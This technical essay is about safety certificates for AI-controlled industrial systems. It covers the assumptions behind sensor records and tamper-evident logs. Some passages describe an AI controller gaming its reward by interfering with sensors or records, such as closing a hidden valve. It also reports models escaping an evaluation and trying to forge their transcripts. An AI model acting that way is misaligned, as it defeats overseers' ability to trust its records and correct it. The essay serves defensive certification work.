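# Tamper-evident records and hardware attestation as assumptions in safety certification

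## What a safety certificate takes from measurement records

A safety certificate is a statement, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system will stay within specified limits. Regulators have long required strict certification for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Some researchers want the same for AI systems, based mainly on a mathematical proof. The proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and measurements are used to check that description against the actual machine. The person judging the certificate usually receives these measurements as a file of numbers that someone else collected and stored.

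For example, an AI system might control the valves and heater of a pressure vessel in a chemical plant. The true pressure must never exceed 10 bar. A sensor produces one reading per second, or 31,536,000 a year, and each reading consists of a digital value, its time and the sensor's identity. Engineers have proved that the AI system keeps the *recorded* pressure at or below 9 bar.

The remaining 1 bar has to cover every difference between the recorded pressure and the actual pressure in the vessel. If the sensor reads 0.4 bar low and the pressure can climb 0.3 bar between two readings, the vessel peaks at 9.7 bar, which is within the limit. If the sensor reads 1.5 bar low, the proof is still valid, but the vessel is at 10.5 bar, which is 0.5 bar over the limit.

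### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a certificate of this kind as the product of three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. For the vessel, it consists of equations for how pressure responds to heat, inflow and the opening of a valve. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, in this case that true pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The verifier supplies a guarantee, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. This guarantee is either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

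Mitsch and Platzer, computer scientists who work on proofs about physical systems, write the claim as A → [α\*]S. If the assumptions A hold at the start, then every run of the model α, repeated any number of times, stays within the safe states S. The formula has no symbol for the vessel itself. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) therefore concludes that such a proof implies the safety of the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

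The world model's adequacy has to be very high when a system runs for a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If one step is one second of the vessel's operation and ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed probability for a full year is about 97 percent. With the same proof and an ε of one in a million, it is practically zero.

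The vessel's proof leaves a further gap because it covers recorded pressure, while the specification covers true pressure. Applying the proof's conclusion to the gas itself requires eight assumptions about the records.

### Fitting the model and checking it

Measurements enter a certificate at two points. The first is before deployment, when engineers use them to fit the world model. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) certify software agents and compute everything from logs except the list of possible states and outcomes. They count how often each action in each state led to each outcome, put a margin of error around the estimated probabilities, and assume the worst case within that margin. This gives a bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome that holds "with confidence 1 − δ over the logs".

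For one state, one action and two possible outcomes, the method uses n logged trials to estimate the probability of each outcome to within half of √((2/n) ln(2/δ)). Suppose the vessel's log holds 10,000 occasions on which the controller closed the feed valve above 8 bar, and the pressure fell every time. With δ at 0.01, the true chance of a failure is at most about 1.6 percent. If the operator had deleted every failed trial until 10,000 successful ones accumulated, the formula would still give 1.6 percent, even if the valve sticks one time in twenty. The confidence level accounts for chance variation in an honest sample, not for deleted records.

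During operation, measurements are needed again to check that the model still fits. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a vehicle that engineers validated for certain weather and sensing conditions, and that must keep checking on the road whether those conditions still hold. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, describe a monitor that compares two successive measurements and tests whether the model allows the change between them. If the modelled quantity can only grow, the model allows a step from 2 to 3 but no decrease. For the vessel, a rise from 8.1 to 8.4 bar with the feed closed and the heater off would count against the model.

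They add that a monitor for a physical system has to act early. Software can stop when it violates a rule, but excess pressure in a physical system can't be undone afterward, so the monitor must hand over to a fallback controller in time to prevent it. Their proofs also allow for sensor error within a stated range, but an invented reading can be off by more than that.

A statistical version of the check makes the dependence on honest readings plainer still. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, start from a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe and whose expected value never rises as the system runs. Their monitor tests the second condition on the observed data:

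- It starts a score at 1. After each measurement it multiplies the score by 1 + λd, where d is the change in B and λ is a stake chosen before the measurement arrives.
- If the condition holds, the score ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. With α at 0.01, the monitor therefore raises the alarm at 100.

In a test on a robot-control policy, the whole procedure added 0.43 milliseconds per step, which is easily fast enough for a vessel with one reading per second. But if B depends only on pressure, and a sensor is stuck at 8.2 bar or a program replays that value, every d is zero, every factor is 1, and the score stays at 1 for as long as the plant runs.

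False readings can also affect later certificates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that errors in observations can spread into unsafe decisions and persist when developers update the model. If an operator refits the vessel's equations each year to the previous year's log, any errors in that log carry over into the next certificate.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the safety conclusion to hold, but that the proof does not establish. For the vessel, it includes the sensor, its cable, the clock, and the technician who calibrates the sensor each spring.

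The idea that a system's security may reduce to the security of some of its components comes from computer security. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, traces it to a 1981 work by Rushby. For verified software, the survey's list of what must be trusted includes formal models of components such as a processor, components that nobody has modelled, and the tools that check the proofs. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explicitly includes hardware and firmware among the trusted components.

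Pure mathematics shows how small a trusted base can get. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody has to trust those lines, because experts had vetted the statement of the theorem, two tools confirmed that the code proves that statement, and several independently written programs checked the proof (Lean community, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

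Even a base this small can fail. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike of bugs that year in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is accepted, and in other checkers. The Lean community responded with more checkers, 36 at the latest count, and with checkers that come with correctness proofs.

The vessel's certificate can rely on all of this for its proof but not for its pressure readings, because nobody can measure a past pressure again the way they can rerun a proof checker on the same file. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, expects the trust base to concentrate in specifications and surrounding assumptions as AI makes proofs easier to produce. The programme lists industrial process control as a possible application, and many of the assumptions there will be about records.

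### Who could gain from a false record

Three parties are involved in the vessel's record, and each could gain from falsifying it. One is the operator, who runs the system and keeps its records. A logged reading of 10.3 bar may lead to a shutdown, an inspection and perhaps the loss of the certificate, so the operator has a reason to delete the reading or never log it. After an accident, the operator might want to add an entry, such as a warning that nobody sent.

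The certifier, who judges whether the safety claim holds, could have a reason to forge records, even though it seems the least likely party to do so. Suppose it approved the vessel in March despite a run of bad readings. In June, it would benefit from a record showing that those readings arrived after the approval. A record that only the certifier can vouch for is therefore weak evidence in a dispute about its own work.

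The AI controller being certified may itself tamper with the records, because training can favour behaviour that produces good readings without safe operation. Dalrymple and colleagues include among the arguments for concern about advanced AI the possibility that a system trained on a reward signal takes control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. If a pressure vessel's controller scores badly whenever recorded pressure passes 9 bar, it can improve its score by holding the pressure down or by interfering with the recording. Both satisfy the property that the engineers proved, so the certificate must separately assume that the controller cannot interfere with the recording.

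It is hard to say how likely this is today. A similar worry about Lean is that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the checker instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but a certificate meant to last for years should not depend on that staying true.

Engineers already use redundancy to handle accidental faults such as sensor drift, disk failure and cable noise. It works well because these faults do not adapt to the defences against them. If each of two sensors fails on one day in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail together on one day in a million. That calculation does not apply to deliberate falsification, because a person with access to the cabinet where both signals arrive can alter both in one visit and make the two values agree. Simple checksums catch random errors in a file, but they do not prevent falsification,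 because whoever edits the file can recompute the checksum.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

Two cryptographic tools address deliberate changes. One is a hash, a short value that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs that produce the same hash. The common procedure SHA-256 turns a single reading, or a year of the vessel's log, into 256 bits. Changing one reading from 8.7 to 8.6 bar produces an entirely different hash.

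*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of one person handing another the hash of a large file on a slip of paper. The file itself can travel by any unreliable route, because the recipient can recompute the hash to check that the right bits arrived. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) similarly compared the SHA-256 hash of an exported file with that of a file another group had published, and found a match. The method depends on who holds the hash, because an operator who keeps both the log and its hash can change both.

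A digital signature also links a record to a particular key holder. It uses two matching numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Suppose the vessel's sensor contains a private key and the certifier has the matching public key. The sensor computes a signature from the private key and the reading "14:03:07, sensor P1, 8.7 bar". The certifier then checks the signature using the reading and the public key. The check succeeds only if someone used that private key on exactly that reading. It does not establish who had the key at the time, or that the pressure was 8.7 bar.

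Hash procedures and signature schemes both become less secure with age. SHA-1, a hash procedure considered sound in 1995, was broken by 2017. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certification authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites' keys, if their own keys use the signature scheme ECDSA P-256. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the day before Google's announcement, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but without an "immediate and widespread threat". Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises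 organisations to keep pace with cryptography, which is developing faster than usual. A pressure vessel can stay in service for decades, so whoever designs its record should expect to replace the signature scheme at least once, and to protect old entries again before the old scheme fails.

Tamper-evident records and hardware attestation don't stop anyone from changing a file. A record is tamper-evident if a later change can be detected, but detection may come after an accident. If someone alters a pressure reading on Tuesday and the vessel bursts on Wednesday, a check on Friday may expose the alteration. The check may not recover the original reading unless someone kept a copy. Tamper-evidence helps a certifier decide whether to believe a record, and it deters an operator who expects someone to look. The controller, the fallback and the relief valve still have to keep the pressure down in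 the meantime.

For the vessel, the builder first lists what the proof assumes about its records. The builder then protects the log with hash trees and outside witnesses, and has the sensor sign each reading. The next step is to attest the software that handles the readings, using a signed report of what a device has loaded and on what hardware. Each measure must be tested against a capable attacker, who may leave entries out, deceive the sensor or open the computer's case. The certificate should state any assumptions that remain.

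## Listing what the proof assumes about its records

The builder looks for the assumptions that connect the proof's limit of 9 bar on recorded pressure to the certificate's limit of 10 bar on true pressure. They start from the certificate and work backward, asking at each step what would have to be true for the certificate's claim to follow.

### From recorded pressure to true pressure

Let m be the recorded pressure and x the true pressure. Two figures from outside the proof relate them. According to its calibration, the vessel's sensor, P1, has an error of at most 0.5 bar. With the heater and the feed both at full power, the pressure can rise by at most 0.4 bar in the second between two readings.

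Now pick any moment during operation, and call the latest reading before it mₖ.

- When the sensor took that reading, x was at most mₖ + 0.5.
- Since then, x has risen by at most 0.4.
- The proof gives mₖ ≤ 9.0.

So x ≤ 9.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 9.9 bar at every moment, with 0.1 bar to spare.

Peters and Parnas (2002), in *Requirements-based Monitors for Real-Time Systems*, worked out this kind of margin for a program that watches another system and reports violations. In their example, a robot arm draws a path through a maze on a tablet that locates the pen to within 2 mm. A pessimistic monitor accepts an observation only if every pen position that could have produced it is acceptable, so it reports a failure 2 mm before the pen enters the forbidden strip along a wall. An optimistic monitor accepts the observation if any of those positions is acceptable. They consider optimistic monitors unsuitable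 for safety-critical systems. For the vessel, a pessimistic monitor accepts readings up to 10 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 9.1 bar, and an optimistic one accepts readings up to 10.5 bar. If the sensor error could reach 9.7 bar, the pessimistic monitor could not accept even a reading of zero, and Peters and Parnas call such a monitor infeasible.

These margins hold only while the sensor behaves as described. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, show what happens to a correctness claim when it doesn't. They separate the physical quantity from the number in the computer's input register, and use five relations. IN states which register values are possible for a given physical history, OUT does the same for the output devices, and NAT states what nature allows. SOF is the behaviour of the software, and REQ is what the customer requires. The software is acceptable if, for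 every possible history,

IN ∧ SOF ∧ OUT ∧ NAT ⇒ REQ.

An implication is true whenever its left side is false. If P1 has drifted by 1.6 bar, IN is false, and the formula holds for any program, including one that leaves the heater on full. The proof is still correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about this vessel.

As a partial remedy, Parnas and Madey suggest adding a second requirement for broken devices, with a weaker IN and a weaker REQ. If the vessel's shell can survive 11 bar, the engineers could add the claim that the gas stays below 11 bar when the sensor error is at most 1.5 bar, since 9.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 10.9. This covers moderate drift, but neither claim covers a sensor that can report anything.

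### The eight record assumptions

Each "if" in the derivation needs a reason to hold. One reason, the limit of 0.4 bar per second, is part of the world model because it depends on the heater and the pipes. The other eight are assumptions about the records. In the histories below, the controller takes its pressure value from the newest log entry, so a false entry misleads both the controller and the certifier. Each history breaks one of the eight assumptions and keeps the other seven, and in each the gas passes 10 bar even though the theorem remains true.

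The proof shows that m is at most 9.0 for one particular program, so the certificate assumes *software identity*, meaning that the software that controls the vessel and handles its readings is the software the engineers examined. Suppose they proved the property for version 2.3 of the controller, and someone installs version 2.4, which heats faster. The gas reaches 10.3 bar, and the log records this accurately, even though the theorem about version 2.3 is still true.

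Concluding that m is within 0.5 bar of x requires several assumptions. One is *accuracy*, meaning that the sensor's value is within 0.5 bar of the pressure at its port, where it meets the gas. This assumption fails if P1's transducer, the part that turns pressure into an electrical signal, ages until its output is 1.6 bar low. The log then shows 8.8 bar while the gas is at 10.4 bar.

*Origin* is the assumption that the identity in each entry belongs to the sensor mounted on this vessel. It can fail even when the sensors are accurate. Suppose a technician accidentally swaps two sensors during maintenance, so that P1 now correctly measures the neighbouring vessel at 8.6 bar. The controller adds heat based on this reading, and the pressure in its own vessel rises to 10.3 bar.

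*Integrity* means that nobody has changed an entry since it entered the log. Suppose the operator, tired of nuisance alarms, installs a database script that rewrites every value above 8.9 as 8.9 before the controller reads it. The controller keeps heating, and the recorded pressure never passes 9 bar. Making the same edit a week later would not affect the vessel, but it would hide the world model's failure from the certifier.

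The claim that pressure has only one second to rise between readings depends partly on *completeness*, the assumption that every reading that was due is in the log. Suppose a network switch restarts and sixty readings never arrive. Without new entries, the controller repeats its last command. The gas climbs to 10.4 bar, the relief valve opens, and the pressure is back at 8.9 bar by the time entries resume. Every entry in the log is true, but a limit of 0.4 bar per second allows a rise of 24 bar during the missing minute.

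The other reason is *timing*, meaning that the sensor took each reading at the time stated in the entry. A fixed delay alone would not break the derivation, because a peak of 10.4 bar would still appear in the log, only later. But suppose P1 has a power-saving mode in which it wakes every ten seconds, takes ten readings in quick succession and stamps them one second apart. The day's log would have all 86,400 entries, each with a correct value, but P1 would take no readings for about nine seconds out of every ten. A surge to 10.4 bar could start and end in that gap without being recorded.

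The certifier can't observe origin or integrity directly. A common solution is for the sensor to sign its readings, which adds the assumption of *key secrecy*, that nobody else can use the private key. Suppose a contractor who loaded the key at the factory keeps a copy. Later, while the gas is at 10.4 bar, someone uses the copy on a laptop to sign a steady series of readings near 8.7 bar and feeds them into the network in place of the sensor's own. The false readings are signed with a key registered to the right sensor, nobody alters an entry after it arrives, and there is an entry for every second.

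*Separation* is the assumption that the certified system cannot affect sensors, keys or records except in ways the world model describes. P1 sits at the end of a short pipe with a cleaning valve, which the engineers left on the controller's network. The world model omits the valve and treats the gas in the pipe and vessel as one body. In training, the controller learned to avoid high readings by closing the valve at the right moment, which traps gas at 8.7 bar in the pipe. P1 measures that gas correctly while the vessel reaches 10.4 bar.

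If separation fails, the other seven assumptions can fail too. A controller that can write to the log can break the log's integrity, and one that can reach the sensor's maintenance port may be able to change the sensor's calibration, clock or key. Evidence that calibration drifts slowly, or that the network rarely drops a reading, applies to accidental faults, not to faults the controller causes.

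### How assumptions go unstated

A model can depend on all eight assumptions even if none of them is written in it. Suppose its safety condition is `pressure <= 9`. In the running plant, that variable holds the newest log entry, but an engineer reading the condition takes it to mean the actual gas pressure. If the certificate's author copies the name, m and x become one symbol. The argument then leaves out the 0.5 bar of sensor error and gives no reason to ask where the number came from.

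Parnas and Madey ask designers to define carefully which physical quantity each variable stands for. They accept that this part of the document has to be in ordinary language. For the vessel, it helps to use two names, such as `gas_pressure` and `logged_pressure`, because a proof checker then rejects any step from one to the other until someone writes down how they are related. A model that numbers its steps 1, 2, 3 doesn't specify how long each step lasts, so the assumption that one step lasts one second must also be written down.

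Separation is even easier to miss because it follows from what the model leaves out. In the vessel's model, the controller can only set the heater, set the feed valve and open the vent. No sequence of these actions can change a log entry or close the cleaning valve, so separation is trivially true within the model. It never appears among the assumptions A in the formula A → [α\*]S because it is built into α, the description of what the system can do. Parnas and Madey note a similar effect with NAT, where designers may assume that the values it leaves out never occur.

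Dalrymple and colleagues rule out such gaps by definition, requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the safety specification and to overestimate them where feasible. An engineer can test the vessel's model against this requirement by listing every cable, network port and software permission of the controller's computer and comparing the list with the three actions. Each item that can reach a sensor, a key or the log needs either an action in the model or a physical barrier.

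Assumptions can also fail later, when someone changes a part that seems unrelated. A requirements handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls the failure to identify assumptions about the environment a common cause of system failure. Its example is an infant incubator's thermostat, which depends on the lower temperature setting being at least 1°F below the upper one. A dial whose pointers move in one-degree steps can guarantee this mechanically, but a digital keypad may not, so replacing the dial with a keypad can cause the unchanged thermostat to fail.

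The handbook advises engineers to give a reason for each assumption and to list it under the outside component that must satisfy it. For example, the incubator's sensor must be accurate to ±0.1°F because otherwise the thermostat can't switch the heat quickly enough. If an assumption involves several components, the FAA wants one of them named as responsible. For the vessel, the entry for accuracy could read: "P1 is within 0.5 bar; the derivation allows 0.6; the calibration technician is responsible." Separation involves the controller's computer, the network, the sensor and the log, so without a named owner, probably nobody will check it.

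### The list that seL4 publishes

The explicit list of assumptions for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is a good model. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C always follow a precise specification, whatever programs run on top. They also stated that they had not proved the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management or the hardware.

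The current list, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, has seven entries:

- The assembly code is correct. On ARM processors this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, which means that nobody has tampered with it and that it runs within its operating conditions.
- The code that manages caches and address translation is correct, and has no effect on how the kernel behaves.
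- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and brings it into a consistent initial state.
- Memory behaves in a certain standard way while the kernel runs. The developers proved conditions that justify this, but the proof checker did not force them to find every necessary condition.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
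- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The proof also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker handled this proof correctly. seL4 describes both assumptions as very unlikely to fail, and advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other seven instead.

Two features of the list are useful for the vessel. The entries give sizes, so a reviewer knows that checking one of them means reading 340 lines. Entries can also be removed. The compiler was on the list in 2009, but an automatic tool now checks the compiled kernel on some processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler there.

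The seL4 project openly describes its assumption about information channels as false, since programs can also leak secrets through timing. It keeps the assumption on the list and concludes only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model. The vessel's builder can limit its conclusion in the same way. If P1 is known to be unreliable above 60°C, the certificate should cover operation only up to 60°C.

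The entry on devices that write to memory directly is the closest to separation. A faulty network card could overwrite the kernel even if the kernel's own code is entirely correct. The hardware entry is the most physical of the seven. If the vessel's logging computer is rated for 50°C and stands in a cabinet that reaches 65°C beside the heater, the hardware assumption fails without any attacker. A thermometer in the cabinet can detect this overheating, which no proof can rule out.

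The seL4 list does not include the truth of incoming data, because the theorem holds without that assumption. A correct kernel passes on a reading of 8.7 bar whatever the actual pressure is. Running the vessel's logger on seL4 would therefore help with integrity and separation inside that computer, but it would not make the readings more accurate.

### The trusted sensors of IoT Notary

An explicit assumption can still be the wrong one to make. *IoT Notary* (Panwar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at the University of California, Irvine, that seals logs of devices connecting to the campus WiFi. Each entry records the device, the time, and the access point, which acts as the sensor. Users can check whether a service provider kept their data only under rules announced in advance. Sealing is fast, taking 310 milliseconds for 37,000 entries, and adds 21 percent to storage.

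Panwar and colleagues assume that the sensors are tamper-proof, which is a much stronger claim than tamper-evident, and that nobody can copy or impersonate them. They therefore do not consider sensors that help the provider fabricate a log. They also assume that no attacker can extract the secret key from SGX, Intel's technology for isolating a program from the rest of the machine. They acknowledge that attackers can infer secrets in SGX from side effects such as memory access patterns, but place these attacks outside the paper's scope.

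In Irvine there is some basis for trusting the sensors, because the university's IT department owns the access points and the suspect is a separate service provider. The vessel's operator, however, owns both the sensor and the log. If the vessel's builder copied the sentence about tamper-proof sensors into the certificate, the certificate would exclude one of the most likely attacks by assumption. As with the incubator's dial, the danger is that an assumption that was reasonable in one setting is reused in another without the facts that supported it.

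Compared with the eight record assumptions, IoT Notary's own list also has a gap. It covers the identity of sensors, the secrecy of the key and the channels between the parties, but not clocks. Yet one of the paper's example rules allows monitoring on the sixth floor only from 9 pm to 9 am. If the clock were two hours fast, the system would accept a connection at 7:30 pm as if it were 9:30 pm, and the sealed log would show no violation.

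### Can a list about the physical world be complete?

Some critics think the whole approach promises too much. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs work on symbols and not on the world. Its example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the craft would land or that a transistor would not fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis perfect software would remove only roughly 20 percent of the risk. Dickson adds that strong guarantees would require complete data on the initial state of the world, which nobody can collect.

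Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that the model can include its own uncertainty. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible.

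The demand for complete data is too strong for the vessel. The limit of 0.4 bar per second holds for every state the gas can be in, so nobody has to measure the temperature at each point inside. The limit has to be high enough, but not exact. Dickson's harder cases, such as predicting whether a new DNA sequence will harm people, have no obvious bound of this kind, and a human body is much harder to bound than a steel tank with one gas in it. One objection, in a comment published with the essay, is that the actual proposals were narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

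The derivation partly answers the worry that the list can never be complete. If the world model and all eight assumptions hold, the gas stays at or below 9.9 bar, so if it passes 10 bar, at least one of them has failed. Nobody can list everything that might make P1 read 0.7 bar low, such as ice in the pipe, a bad solder joint or a loud noise at the wrong frequency. The accuracy assumption covers all of these causes, including ones nobody has thought of, because it limits the size of the error, whatever its source.

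The same objection applies when the certifier asks why anyone should believe the 0.5 bar figure. Most evidence for accuracy is evidence against particular causes of error. For example, yearly calibration catches drift, and a shielded cable keeps out radio noise. Engineers have no test for a cause they haven't listed. seL4 acknowledges that "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world" always remains and needs validation by other means. Proposed sensors that provably meet their specification, or that provably erase their keys when opened, would lower that level but not remove it.

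The first half of the reply is convincing. A plant without any proof, where a worker watches a dial, also relies on the dial being accurate and on the worker staying awake. Testing has the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that completes a million safe test miles. Other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, so the test result no longer applies.

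The second half, that a model makes the assumptions explicit, is true only of the assumptions its authors wrote down. A model with one variable called `pressure` and three permitted actions makes none of the eight assumptions explicit. The argument from capable AI systems doesn't help either. The controller that learned to close the cleaning valve had an accurate representation of the plant, but the certificate didn't include it.

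Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend runtime monitoring, but how much it helps depends on where the monitor gets its data. Peters and Parnas distinguish a software monitor, which receives the same input values as the system it monitors, from a system monitor, which has its own input devices. A software monitor on the vessel would read the same log as the controller, so neither would detect a plausible series of false readings near 8.7 bar. A system monitor with its own gauge could measure the actual pressure of 10.4 bar.

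Threat modelling and the derivation work better together than separately. Working backwards from the certificate gives a threat modeller eight specific questions and shows how large a fault must be to matter. With the proof's limit at 9.0 bar and a possible rise of 0.4 bar, the vessel can tolerate a combined sensor error of 0.6 bar from all causes. An error of 0.7 bar would mean the gas can reach 10.1 bar.

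## Building a log in which later changes show

Integrity is the only one of the eight record assumptions that a log's own design can support. Suppose P1 records 9.2 bar, just above the 9.1 bar that the pessimistic monitor accepts, and a week later the operator wants to change the entry to 8.9. The builder must design the log so that a certifier who checks it will find the edit.

### Four readings in a hash chain

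The simplest arrangement is a hash chain. The log starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a string of zeros. For each new reading rᵢ, the logger computes hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and stores hᵢ beside the reading.

| Entry | Reading | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:03:07, P1, 8.8 bar | h₁ = H(h₀, r₁) |
| 2 | 14:03:08, P1, 8.9 bar | h₂ = H(h₁, r₂) |
| 3 | 14:03:09, P1, 9.2 bar | h₃ = H(h₂, r₃) |
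| 4 | 14:03:10, P1, 8.9 bar | h₄ = H(h₃, r₄) |

If the operator changes the third reading to 8.9, the certifier recomputes the hash of entry 3 and gets a value other than h₃. If the operator replaces h₃ as well, entry 3 passes but entry 4 fails, because the logger computed h₄ from the old h₃.

Experiments confirm this for careless tampering. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a record-keeping layer for AI-assisted data work, reports 2,000 trials in which a program edited, moved, deleted or inserted an entry. The check detected the change every time. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar design for AI agents, a plain chain caught edits and deletions at nine out of ten positions. It missed those at the last position because there was no later entry to check against.

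An operator who changes r₃ can also recompute h₃, then h₄, and so on to the end of the log. The result is a valid chain, and recomputing a year of readings takes an ordinary computer less than a minute. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Whoever controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. They can also remove entries from the end, because the first three entries of a valid four-entry chain are themselves a valid chain.

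Both attacks fail if someone else holds a hash. Suppose the certifier noted h₄ and the number 4 at 14:04. Any later change to the first four readings gives a different fourth hash, and a log with only three entries is too short. The number tells the certifier which entry the hash belongs to. For this reason, each checkpoint in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on safeguards for autonomous AI agents, is a signed statement of both the log's length and its latest hash at one moment.

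The hash must also be stored where the AI system under certification cannot change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident that year in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security evaluation and accessed other companies' systems. Outside investigators documented the agents' attempts to forge, edit or delete the transcripts of their actions. A copy of h₄ on the same disk as the log gives no protection if the vessel's controller can write to that disk.

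### Adding a secret key

A logger can also mix a secret key into each hash. The result is called a message authentication code, or tag, and only someone with the key can compute or check it. *Safety Does Not Compose* gives a short proof that this stops anyone without the key from producing a false log that passes the check. In any such log, the first entry that differs from the true log has a valid tag on data the logger never tagged. Whoever produced that tag must have had the key or broken the tag procedure.

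Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a keyed chain that stores human decisions about halted AI agents. Each log had ten entries, and a program altered it in one of five ways:

- It changed a value in a middle entry.
- It removed a middle entry.
- It swapped the first two entries.
- It replaced a tag with random characters.
- It forged the first entry's tag and copied the forgery into the second entry, so that the two seemed to fit.

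The program made each of five alterations 100 times, and the check caught all 500. This is good evidence that the software does what it should, but weak evidence that it would catch tampering on the vessel, because the attacker in the test never had the key and the vessel's operator owns the computer that stores it. Repeating the same alteration 100 times also adds little to testing it once, and none of the five alterations removed entries from the end of the log.

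If the operator gave the certifier the key so that it could check entries, the certifier could forge them too. Digital signatures avoid this because the certifier needs only the public key. The operator would still have the private key.

### Keys that change with every entry

An outside intruder is easier to defend against than the operator. Someone who breaks into the logging computer at 15:00 may want to alter what it recorded at 14:03, perhaps to hide an earlier attack. If the computer uses one key all day, an intruder who finds it can retag the whole log.

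Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, prevent this by changing the key after every entry. Their log also hides its contents from unauthorised readers, but the part that protects integrity is simple:

1. At the start, the logger and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key A₀.
2. For entry j, the logger extends the hash chain and uses key Aⱼ to compute a tag on the chain's newest hash.
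3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁, as a hash of Aⱼ, and erases Aⱼ.

The intruder at 15:00 finds only the current key. To alter the entry from 14:03:09 undetected, the intruder would need the key from 3,411 steps earlier, and nobody can run a hash backward. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key in turn and check every tag. A break-in does not let the intruder forge earlier entries, a property cryptographers call forward integrity.

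Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once intruders control the machine, they can make it write whatever they want. They add that preventing deletions requires write-once hardware, such as a printer that records entries on paper, and that a logger with a constant, reliable connection to the trusted machine can simply send each entry there. One reading per second is very little data, so the vessel's builder should send each reading to the trusted machine and use changing keys to protect entries made while the connection is down.

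The operator is harder to guard against than an intruder because the operator runs the logger from the first day and can copy A₀ before the machine erases it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey stated that such logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes the entries. Forward integrity therefore protects an honest operator against intruders but doesn't protect the certifier against a dishonest operator.

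Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two further gaps. One is that an intruder can cut off the end of the log, because each tag covers only the entries up to that point. If the intruder deletes everything from 14:03:09 on, what remains is a correct log that stops at 14:03:08. The trusted machine can detect the deletion only if it has an expected number of entries to check against. Ma and Tsudik note that a fixed logging rate would solve this, but they consider it wasteful for most systems, which log events as they happen. The vessel already logs one reading per second, so the solution requires no extra logging here.

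The other gap appears when an inspector checks the log before the trusted machine has received all of it. Suppose the last upload was at noon and the intruder breaks in at 14:10. The intruder lowers the 14:03:09 reading, recomputes the hashes from there, leaves the old tags unchanged, and uses the current key to make valid tags from 14:10 on. At 15:00 the inspector sends the trusted machine only the latest hash and tag, which match. The trusted machine detects the forgery only when it gets the full log and checks every tag.

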